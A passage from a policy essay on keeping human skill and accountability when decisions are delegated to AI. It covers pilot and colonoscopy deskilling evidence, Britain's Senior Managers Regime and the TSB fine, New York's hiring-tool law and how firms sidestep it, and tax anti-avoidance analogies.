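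Other evidence is less reassuring about handling. In a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study, described in the inspector general's audit, 30 experienced airline pilots flew manoeuvres with only basic instruments. They needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standard and averaged between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre. Yet 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Basic instruments also demand more thinking, so the low scores don't show that poor handling was the cause. But the results suggest that a regulator should not rely on pilots to judge their own skill. *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from the regional safety group RASG-PA, includes 5,650 survey responses about how pilots lose skills without practice, and the same problem limits their value.

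IATA attributes 63 of the 270 fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025 (23%) to errors in manual handling or use of the flight controls. That share is enough to show that handling matters, but not that automation caused the errors, because pilots without autopilots make them too.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

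The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies but had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classifies such before-and-after results as a signal that needs further testing. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may have kept the skill but become used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth on the screen.

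A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first.

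The Norwegian trial was larger and followed the same doctors throughout, so it should count for more, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a possible fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which doctors might stop looking for because AI is particularly good at finding them.

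AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently, though the study included only six doctors. Together, these results support regularly testing people's unaided skill, but they are not yet enough to assume that the skill has been lost.

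### A manual quota for loan officers

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 loan applications a day and a regulator requires officers to decide 5% of them, or 100, without AI. At 20 minutes each, these take about 33 hours, so the bank needs six officers who can each spend six hours a day on them.

If the bank had to switch its system off, however, it would need 111 officers to handle all 2,000 applications. The six officers who are in practice could handle about one in 20. A quota therefore has to be based on how many decisions the bank must be able to make without the system. If the regulator wants the bank to keep making a fifth of its loan decisions during a long failure, the bank needs at least 22 practised officers and enough manual cases to keep them all in practice. The regulator should also have the cases drawn at random, or the bank will give its officers the easiest ones.

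Applicants would suffer most of the harm from mistakes. Suppose the system refuses 4% of people who would have repaid, and an officer out of practice refuses 8%. If all 100 applicants assessed manually each day would have repaid, the quota causes four extra wrongful refusals. The plumber could lose the van so that a bank's staff stay in practice, which is hard to justify to the plumber.

The bank can avoid most of this harm by having the officer record a decision and reasons before seeing the system's score. If the officer and the system disagree, a second officer examines the file before the bank sends a letter. At the error rates above, and if their mistakes are unrelated, about 11 of the 100 files would go to the second officer. The officer and the system would both wrongly refuse the same applicant in only about one case in 300. In practice their mistakes overlap more, but the applicant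 is still better protected than by either one alone. The bank also gets a regular sample of human judgements that the score has not influenced.

An intelligence agency could use the same order of work. For one report in ten, an analyst would write an assessment from the original intercepts and cables before opening the AI's summary, and a colleague would compare the two before either reached a minister. The agency should not run the exercise without that comparison, because the people who would suffer from a missed warning of an attack have no say in how it trains its analysts. With the comparison in place, the main drawback is the extra time, and the agency would have to suspend the quota in a fast-moving crisis.

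### What a simulator can replace

Practice on real cases works less well outside aviation, where people may learn of their mistakes late or never. They can repeat a task for years without improving if nobody tells them when they are wrong. A pilot who drifts off course sees it within seconds, but a loan officer may wait two years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and never finds out whether an applicant the bank refused would have repaid. An analyst may never learn whether a warning was right.

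In a simulator, people can check their decisions against known outcomes. The bank could give officers old applications with the outcomes hidden and mark their decisions the same afternoon. But it has outcomes only for people it lent to, so the exercise would show whether officers approve bad loans but reveal little about whether they refuse good ones. An agency could likewise give analysts a disguised past crisis, but they couldn't get information that nobody collected at the time.

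Simulators are also the only sensible place to practise rare disasters, such as stalls, that would be too dangerous to rehearse with passengers aboard. They are less effective at preparing pilots for surprise. The inspector general's audit describes a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies both in the predictable form common in training and without warning. The study found that the practised responses might not carry over well to real flights. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey, adds that simulators are forgiving and lack real traffic, weather and fatigue. He says even a senior instructor struggled to fly straight and level after switching the automation off.

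The best rule would probably combine a small amount of supervised real work with unannounced tests. The regulator should choose who takes the tests, because a bank would otherwise send its best officer. If staff fail, there should be a consequence, such as a larger manual quota until they pass.

### Skills that can lapse

Few people regret that airlines stopped carrying navigators who found an aircraft's position from the stars. Practice takes time that people could spend learning something more useful, and if the machine is better, each case handled manually gets slightly worse service.

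Colonoscopy shows how strong this objection can be. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by roughly 9 and 14 percentage points. Suppose doctors who rely on AI do get 6 points worse without it, as in Poland. Even with the smaller gain, the AI would have to be unavailable for 60% of procedures before patients as a group were worse off than if they had never had it. The real gain may be smaller, since Pedersen and colleagues note that studies in ordinary practice have questioned such gains. If it were 3 points, the figure would be 33%, still far more downtime than any hospital would tolerate.

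The objection therefore holds for many skills. A hospital whose system fails can postpone most colonoscopies or install a competitor's software. People can also relearn a skill if there is time. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, after the navy began to worry about attacks on satellite navigation.

The pilots of Air France 447 had less than five minutes to recover the aircraft, so people have to keep practising any skill they would need immediately. They also have to keep practising the skills they use to notice the machine's mistakes, because otherwise nobody will know that there is a reason to relearn anything. Switching to a competitor's software keeps the service running but doesn't address Kulveit and colleagues' concern, since an organisation that can only replace one AI with another still can't refuse to delegate.

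A bank could apply this distinction within a single job. Its loan officers can safely forget how to calculate a repayment schedule by hand, because any spreadsheet can do it. But they should keep reading bank statements so that they can tell if the AI has mistaken the plumber's quiet winter for a lost contract.

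## Britain's Senior Managers Regime and the named accountable person

Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires a bank to name the executive who answers for each part of its business. The regime does not restrict automation, but it gives that executive a motive to limit any use of it they could not defend. It also gives them a reason to listen to loan officers who can still spot a bad score, who make little difference if nobody senior has such a reason.

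Suppose the engineers at the plumber's bank want the AI to refuse loans by itself, and the director of lending must approve this. If the system wrongly turns away self-employed people for a year, the regulator will ask what the director did to prevent it. Before approving it, a prudent director would want a test on past applications, a monthly report of refusals by occupation and a way to switch the system off. If the engineers can't provide these, the director will probably leave the decisions with the officers. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising an earlier FCA view, noted that the regime creates an incentive to collect data on what a technology does.

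This indirect limit loosens as the AI improves, because the director can use better test results to defend delegating more. That suits anyone worried about faulty systems, but it does little for Kulveit and colleagues' concern, since a director could defend giving every loan decision to a system that makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers. The director might even find it harder to defend keeping officers who are prejudiced against the self-employed.

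### Approval, a written statement and reasonable steps

A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, and has applied to banks since 7 March 2016. Parliament later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. The FCA enforces it together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

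A regulator must approve each senior manager before they take up the role. The bank must file a statement of responsibilities for each one, and a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. An inspector can therefore look up the name of the person responsible for lending.

To establish misconduct under the main statutory duty, a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that a senior manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their area of the business complies with the rules. The regulators can fine a manager or ban them from the industry.

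### The burden of proof that Parliament reversed and then restored

As first enacted in 2013, the regime would have been much stricter because it put the burden of proof on managers. Once a regulator had proved that the firm committed a breach and that the manager was responsible for the activity, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless he or she could prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop this reversed burden, and Parliament removed it in 2016, before it took effect. The Treasury was about to extend the regime to thousands of smaller firms and considered the reversed burden disproportionate for them. Critics had also questioned whether it was compatible with human rights law. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, described the change as one of process more than substance.

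The burden of proof could matter a good deal for AI. Under the 2013 act, a director who claimed to have read the monthly reports and asked hard questions would have needed minutes and emails to prove it. Under the present law, the regulator has to prove that the director fell short. Colorado also reversed the burden, because the firm holds the records. But British regulators can demand a bank's documents and interview its staff, so they need the reversal less than a state department with two days a week for the job. A manager who might lose a career also has a stronger claim to be presumed innocent than an employer who might have to send out explanations.

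### The letter that TSB's technology chief relied on

The closest precedent for delegation to an AI system is a failed computer migration run by a supplier. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, still used the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. In April 2018 it moved to a new platform supplied by SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent company, Sabadell. Customer data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB needed at least eight months to resolve it.

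Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers and regarded four of them as critical. On 5 April, with some tests unfinished, SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident that the platform would be ready. Three of the four critical suppliers had confirmed that they were prepared, and the fourth did so on 10 April, but all but one of these confirmations mentioned outstanding work.

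On 17 April Abarca assured the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was ready and that its confirmation could "be relied upon". The memorandum recommending the migration was 972 pages long, but the board's papers did not include the letter. TSB went ahead with the migration that weekend.

The PRA found that Abarca had relied too heavily on a letter that partly described good intentions and expectations. He had not asked for an updated letter before giving his assurance, or checked whether SABIS had examined its own suppliers' claims. He also had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services the bank had moved early, such as cash machines and the mobile app. Contracts that complied with the outsourcing rules did not excuse him, and the PRA stated that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

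The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and took off 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, about 38 days' pay. TSB had paid the PRA £18.9 million.

A bank that buys a lending model could face the same problem TSB had with SABIS. The supplier might write to the bank that the model's overall accuracy is good and that it expects no problems in the remaining tests on self-employed applicants. A director who passed on that assurance without seeing the finished tests would repeat Abarca's mistake. The director should also reassess the supplier whenever the model goes wrong in a small trial, as TSB should have reassessed SABIS after the early problems.

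The comparison fails on detection. TSB's failure was obvious almost immediately because customers could not get into their accounts. A model that wrongly refuses a few plumbers each week causes no outage, so the regulator may never have a reason to investigate. Personal liability therefore works best against large, visible failures. To apply it to small bad decisions that accumulate slowly, regulators would first need something like the sampling or planted errors that could test insurers' doctors.

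### Many investigations, few fines

Few penalties for this kind of failure have been published. O'Connor, in an article on its lessons, called the TSB case a "relatively rare example" of action against an individual under the regime. The best-known earlier case, a fine of about £642,000 on Barclays' chief executive Jes Staley in 2018, concerned his own attempt to identify a whistleblower, not his supervision of anything he had delegated.

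Investigations are more common than fines. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* cites FCA figures of 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other individuals in April 2022. The law firm expected more fines within one or two years, but few of those investigations appear to have led to a fine.

A low number of fines could mean that managers have become careful, or that regulators struggle to prove their cases. The size of Abarca's fine suggests that fines are a weak deterrent. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of failing badly, and a bad failure has a 10% chance of leading to a personal fine. With a fine the size of Abarca's, an executive's expected loss would be about £400, which a modest bonus for cutting costs would easily outweigh. If the same case also ended the executive's career and cost them five years of Abarca's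 pay, the expected loss would be about £19,000. The regime probably deters executives mostly through the threat of a lost career and the prospect of a long investigation. The PRA took almost exactly five years after the migration to fine Abarca.

### Who answers for a bank's AI

The regime has no separate role for AI. Responsibility for a loan system could go to the technology chief, whose staff run it, or to the director of lending, whose officers use it. If the system refuses loans to too many plumbers, the technology chief can blame the lending department for using it badly, and the director of lending can blame the technology. TSB had also divided responsibility for outsourcing between two managers, but its documents clearly made Abarca responsible for SABIS. A bank could likewise record that the director of lending is responsible for every refusal, whether a person or the system made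 it, and that the technology chief is responsible for whether the system works as specified.

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on accountability and the level of assurance it expects. The FCA replied in April by pointing to a 2024 document that explains how the existing rules apply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In that document, according to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, the regulators said the regime already provided clear accountability for AI.

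The Mills Review in July largely agreed, finding that the framework "remains sound" (Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026), but it expected increasing strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), expected the regime to stay as it is, with some clarification for autonomous systems.

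In October the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reported that Rundle, a partner at the law firm, complained that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects. A month later the FCA turned to AI agents. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), its main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that a firm's obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

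The regulators are clear that a senior manager answers for what an AI does, but much less clear about how much checking is enough. An executive cannot review each of the 10,000 payments an agent makes in an hour. Reasonable steps would have to include measures such as a spending cap, an alarm for unusual patterns and staff checks on a daily sample. Until the FCA specifies some of these, managers may reject useful systems out of caution or assume that a letter from the supplier is enough.

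### A lighter regime

The regulators were cutting the regime's paperwork while they extended these expectations to AI. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* explains that the government, the FCA and the PRA want to reduce the regime's overall burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability robust. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists the first changes, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026. They include changes to statements of responsibilities and to the category of senior manager to which Abarca belonged.

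Further cuts need legislation, which the government announced in the King's Speech in May. According to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*, these cuts should remove the certification rules from statute. The rules require employers to certify every year that staff below senior managers are fit for their jobs.

Issuing certificates less often would hardly affect the limit on delegation, because the senior executive would still be accountable for the system. Out-of-date statements of responsibilities would weaken it more. If a bank installs an AI in March but doesn't record who is responsible for it until September, anyone investigating a failure in May could find that two executives each thought the other was responsible.

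### American executives and the defence of not knowing

The United States applied a similar idea to company accounts after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports and assess its internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than Abarca's. But prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the act, maintained that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A knowledge test would be a poor limit on AI, because an executive who never asked how a system worked could honestly claim ignorance. Under Britain's test of reasonable steps, the failure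 to ask is itself the offence. Sarbanes-Oxley also led many executives to collect certificates from the managers below them, who did the same with their own subordinates. This can bring problems to light, but it can also produce a chain of people relying on each other's signatures, as at TSB.

### When the blame lands on the wrong person

Naming an accountable person can also be unjust. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest human may be blamed despite having had little control, while the technology's reputation is unharmed.

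Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had given the operators misleading information about the water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault. Elish finds a subtler version of the problem in the crash of Air France 447. Certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

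The Uber crash in Tempe fits the pattern too. The operator was not watching the road, but Uber's software had misidentified Elaine Herzberg, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its operators could not see. The blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because the public heard of the case only after months of inquiries. Elish studies how people perceive blame and does not examine legal liability. A slow formal investigation may therefore assign blame better than early news coverage does.

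One answer to Elish's problem is to hold whoever decides to deploy the system responsible. The operator in Tempe did not choose to remove the second crew member or turn off the brakes. Britain's regime largely follows this approach, much as the military doctrine of command responsibility makes the officer in charge answerable for what soldiers do. Under the regime, regulators would pursue the director who installed the loan system, whereas a rule that relies on a reviewer's signature tends to expose the loan officer who signed off.

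Deploying a system does not always mean controlling it. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents a paper on Spanish and French law which argues that liability should not pass automatically to the deployer when the operator lacked control. A court should ask who controlled the conditions that mattered. If a supplier changes its model without telling the bank and introduces a defect, the director who chose to deploy the system had no control over that change. The director might still be at fault for signing a contract that allowed unannounced changes.

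Abarca does not look like a moral crumple zone on this test. He designed and managed the migration, and had played a key part in postponing it once. Others shared that control, including the board and the parent company that wanted the move, but he is the only individual the regulators are known to have fined over it.

### Conditions for a name to matter

Naming an executive is likely to change how a firm uses AI only if the executive bears the penalty personally, knows what the system is doing and can stop it. Otherwise, a bank could appoint a head of AI accountability with no say over its products and keep using AI as before.

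British rules mostly satisfy the condition about penalties. A firm may not pay a fine that the FCA imposes on an employee or insure against it, though insurance can cover legal defence costs. The firm could also pay its senior managers more to compensate them for the risk, but the fine would still deter them, because they would get the extra pay regardless and could avoid the fine by being careful.

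It is harder to guarantee that the accountable person gets the right information. TSB's board had 972 pages but not the one letter that would have shown how much was unfinished. A director of lending who receives only an average accuracy figure each month could miss a serious problem in how the system treats self-employed applicants. The director also needs refusal rates for different groups, the results of tests with planted errors and a record of how often officers overrule the system, preferably from someone who doesn't report to the team that built it.

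The power to stop a system can also disappear. TSB could have postponed the migration until the last moment, but once it had moved, going back to the Lloyds platform was practically impossible. The director of lending may have the right to switch off the AI, but if the bank needs 111 officers to replace it and has only six in practice, using that right would close the lending business. A regulator could test this by requiring the director to switch the system off for a day at short notice and counting how many applications the bank still decides.

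## New York's hiring law and the ways firms step outside a limit

A director can be held responsible for a bank's AI only if the bank accepts that the AI makes decisions. With most limits on delegation, the firm is the first to judge whether its system is covered. That judgement matters a great deal under New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates software that screens applicants for jobs and promotions. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, but outsiders usually can't tell whether an employer is breaking it or is exempt.

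### What the law covers

The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) in November of that year. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city 10 business days' notice. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

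The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8. American regulators start to suspect discrimination when the ratio falls below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. Like Colorado's act, the law makes delegation more expensive but doesn't forbid it, which gives employers a reason to stay outside its scope.

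The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrowed that phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Under the city's rule, a score worth half of a hiring decision doesn't substantially assist it if an interview is worth the other half, though most people would say it does. The employer therefore doesn't need an audit, even though the score could determine who gets the job. Suppose interviewers give nearly everybody 7 or 8 out of 10, while the software's scores range from 2 to 10. The software then largely sets the ranking. An applicant with 8 from the interviewers and 4 from the software averages 6, while one with 7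 and 9 averages 8.

The rule also covers only tools in which a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. A points formula that a manager writes by hand falls outside the law, even if it alone decides to reject every applicant. The city was stricter about early screening, requiring an audit for software that only sorts CVs, even if a person makes the final choice.

### Why nobody could count the violations

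In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students would also have missed any notice that an employer sent only by email.

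Even a perfect search would not have shown how many employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and disliked the result. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance", because researchers can count only the employers that comply. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers for the study, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

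The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer might reasonably fear the audit more than the fine, since a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a federal case could cost much more.

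The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, which misrouted 75% of them.

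The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints and received very few. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), tells people to include the name and type of the tool when they complain, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department did not consistently use the city's technology office when determining whether the law covered a tool.

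Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. With more inspectors, the department should find more defective audits, but to apply the law to an employer that denies being covered, it would still have to show how much weight that employer gave a tool's score.

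### Splitting, relabelling and advisory framing

A firm can split an AI's share of a decision into parts that each fall below the legal threshold. Suppose an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a work sample 30%. The score counts for more than any other criterion, so the employer needs an audit. The employer then replaces the score with two from the same supplier, one for "skills" and one for "potential", worth 20% each. The interview now outweighs either score, so on a literal reading of the law the employer no longer needs an audit, even though AI scores still carry 40% of the weight.

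A firm can also step outside the limit by splitting a decision over time. The department's guidance exempts software that scans a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet applicants. An employer could let AI choose 50 people from 10,000 profiles, invite them to apply, and have managers carefully interview all 50. The other 9,950 would never learn that software had passed them over. Two companies can also divide a decision between them, as SCHUFA and its client lenders did.

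Relabelling means renaming a process, for example as triage, routing or workflow, without changing it. From 2015, Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. It maintained that the tool only allocated work and that officials made the decisions. Campaigners argued in court that a red rating made a refusal more likely, and the Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020 without accepting their allegations. A bank could go further by sending every low-scoring application, including the plumber's, to a queue called "further information", assigning nobody to the queue and closing each file after 60 days. The plumber would then be denied a loan without the bank recording a refusal.

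Some firms that relabel their tools may sincerely believe the law does not cover them. *Null Compliance* describes one employer that posted a bias audit even though it argued, in a long disclaimer, that its tool was not legally an automated employment decision tool. The employer may have been right.

Under advisory framing, the firm tells its staff they are free to disagree with the software. Several employers in the study assured applicants that they did not "solely rely" on such tools. That does not exempt an employer from Local Law 144, which also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion. But the assurance is easy to give, and applicants have no way to test it. Staff may also have little real freedom to disagree, as the allegations about UnitedHealth's 1% limit suggest. Colorado's exclusion for tools that summarise or route information could encourage both relabelling and advisory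 framing, since a firm has to describe what its tool is for before anyone can check.

### When a firm really gives the decision back

One company told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The company changed its process to avoid the law, and in doing so complied with it. If people really make the decisions again, a limit on delegation has worked, whatever the firm's motive.

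Working hours can help distinguish such a firm from one that has only changed its paperwork. Suppose software rejects 800 of 1,000 applicants, and recruiters spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 200, or about 33 hours. If the recruiters take over the first screening and spend five minutes on each of the 1,000, they need about 83 more hours. An employer that calls its scores "advisory" but still uses only 33 hours of recruiters' time has probably changed very little. A firm is unlikely to pay for the extra hours just to make that label look true, although the hours don't prove that anybody read the applications carefully.

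*Null Compliance* proposes to remove most of the employer's discretion over whether the law applies. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. An inspector could then tell whether a system is covered by looking at the screen. But an employer would need an audit if a score appeared beside an applicant's name, even if its recruiters read every application properly, so it would have less reason to return the decision to its recruiters. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that the present definition may encourage employers to rely less on software. The broad definition still seems right for a modest duty such as an audit or a notice. It would be too broad for a ban, which would penalise employers for displaying a number that their staff ignore.

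### What tax law does about linked steps

Tax authorities have dealt with similar manoeuvres for about a century. In 1928 an American taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory, set up a company for six days so that she could receive shares through a corporate reorganisation, which the law taxed more lightly. The Supreme Court disregarded the reorganisation in 1935 because it had no business purpose, but confirmed that people may legally reduce their taxes. An employer may likewise stop using a tool to avoid an audit.

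American courts have since developed the step transaction doctrine, which treats linked steps as one transaction. They use three tests. Under the strictest, steps are linked if the parties were already committed to the later ones when they took the first. Under another, steps are linked if they would have been pointless without each other. Under the broadest, they are linked if they were all parts of a plan to reach one result.

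The employer with two 20% scores would probably fail the second test if it bought them together and always added them up. The broadest test might treat every stage of recruitment as one, since they all serve to fill the job. The doctrine's main drawback is that a firm can't be sure in advance which test a court will use. However, the evidence is fairly easy to get. An investigator would need the supplier's contract, the design documents and the formula that combines the scores, and would not have to establish what any recruiter was thinking.

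A regulator could make the result more predictable by deciding in advance which steps to add together. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must treat several transactions in one day as one if they know that they were made by or for the same person. A hiring rule could similarly add up the weights of all automated scores for one applicant and one job. The two scores would again count as 40% and outweigh the interview.

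A fixed rule encourages people to find ways around it. Somebody with $18,000 in cash can deposit half on Monday and half on Tuesday to avoid the bank's report on large cash transactions, so Congress also made it a crime to split transactions for that purpose. An employer could similarly avoid New York's hiring law by moving its use of the software to before anybody applies.

General anti-avoidance rules are meant for tax schemes that the drafters did not foresee. Britain's 2013 rule applies if a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement was abusive, meaning that entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority must prove this, and courts must take account of approved guidance and the opinions of an independent panel.

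A similar rule for AI would reach further than the step transaction doctrine and leave firms less certain of their position, especially in the years before any guidance or panel existed. It would also require evidence of purpose. A supplier's sales presentation promising that two smaller scores would "take you out of Local Law 144" would be excellent evidence, but well-advised firms would avoid putting such claims in writing.

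A test based only on purpose would also catch the company that stopped using its tools in New York. American tax law has a better test for that case. Under a 2010 statute, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and must have a substantial purpose besides the tax. Only the first requirement transfers well to AI limits, where a regulator could ask whether a reorganisation changed who makes the decisions, apart from its effect on the firm's legal duties. A firm would pass if its recruiters took over the first screening, but not if it only split one score into two.

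### Testing the effect of a score

A court or regulator can also judge a firm's process by what happens to people, rather than by what the firm calls it. If 98% of the applicants sent to the bank's "further information" queue get no loan, the bank is refusing them. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 when a tool's output is a substantial factor in altering the outcome of an employment decision. Investigators there will therefore need a way to measure effects.

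An employer can test whether a tool influences recruiters by hiding its score for a random half of the applications and comparing the results. Agreement between the recruiters and the tool doesn't prove influence on its own. Suppose recruiters reject 95% of low-scoring applicants when they see the score and 60% when they don't. Seeing the score then raises the rejection rate by 35 percentage points. If the rates were 95% and 94%, the recruiters would probably have made nearly all of those decisions without the score. Hiding scores is fairer to applicants than showing recruiters false ones.

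A test of effects gives firms little certainty, because they learn whether the law covers them only after using the tool, and the answer could change when new recruiters arrive. The experiment also needs many applicants. With 100 low-scoring applicants in each half, a gap of 35 points would be unmistakable, but an employer that fills five jobs a year could learn almost nothing.

### Making the supplier or the employer answer

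The supplier of a scoring tool often knows more about it than the employer does. But Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, and the department's guidance says the supplier is not responsible for the audit. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court took the opposite approach and counted the supplier's score as the decision.

Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software. Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated screening to Workday, which would make it their agent. The judge was ruling on Mobley's allegations and did not find that the software had discriminated.

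Counting upstream scores makes it harder for two companies to split a decision between them. But a supplier may not know how its customers use a score, and the same product could be decisive at one company and ignored at another. An investigator would need decisions from several customers and any default cutoff the supplier set. A city may also lack power over a supplier based elsewhere, as *Null Compliance* points out.

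Shifting the burden of proof to the firm, as Colorado does, makes the firm produce the records. Firms can be fairly certain where they stand if the regulator lists the evidence it will accept, but a careful employer with poor records may lose.

New York could start more simply by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly list of its hiring software and, for each product, either link to an audit or explain why the law doesn't require one. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly be in breach. Part of the burden would fall on employers that use no hiring software, which would have to file a form saying so.

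Some employers would leave products off the list. The city already relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and a separate audit by the comptroller examined that practice in 2026, according to City & State (2026). The department could check employers' lists against suppliers' customer records, and a single invoice would be enough to reveal a missing product. The department would know which employers to ask, but it would still have to investigate any claim that a listed score carried little weight.

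## Fixed rules or broad standards: drafting the limit

Employers in New York could decide for themselves that the hiring law did not cover them, because coverage depended on how much weight they gave a score. Whoever drafts a limit on delegation has to choose a bright-line rule, a standard, or a combination of the two. Legal scholars worked out the main advantages of each long before anyone proposed to limit AI.

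### What a rule costs and what a standard costs

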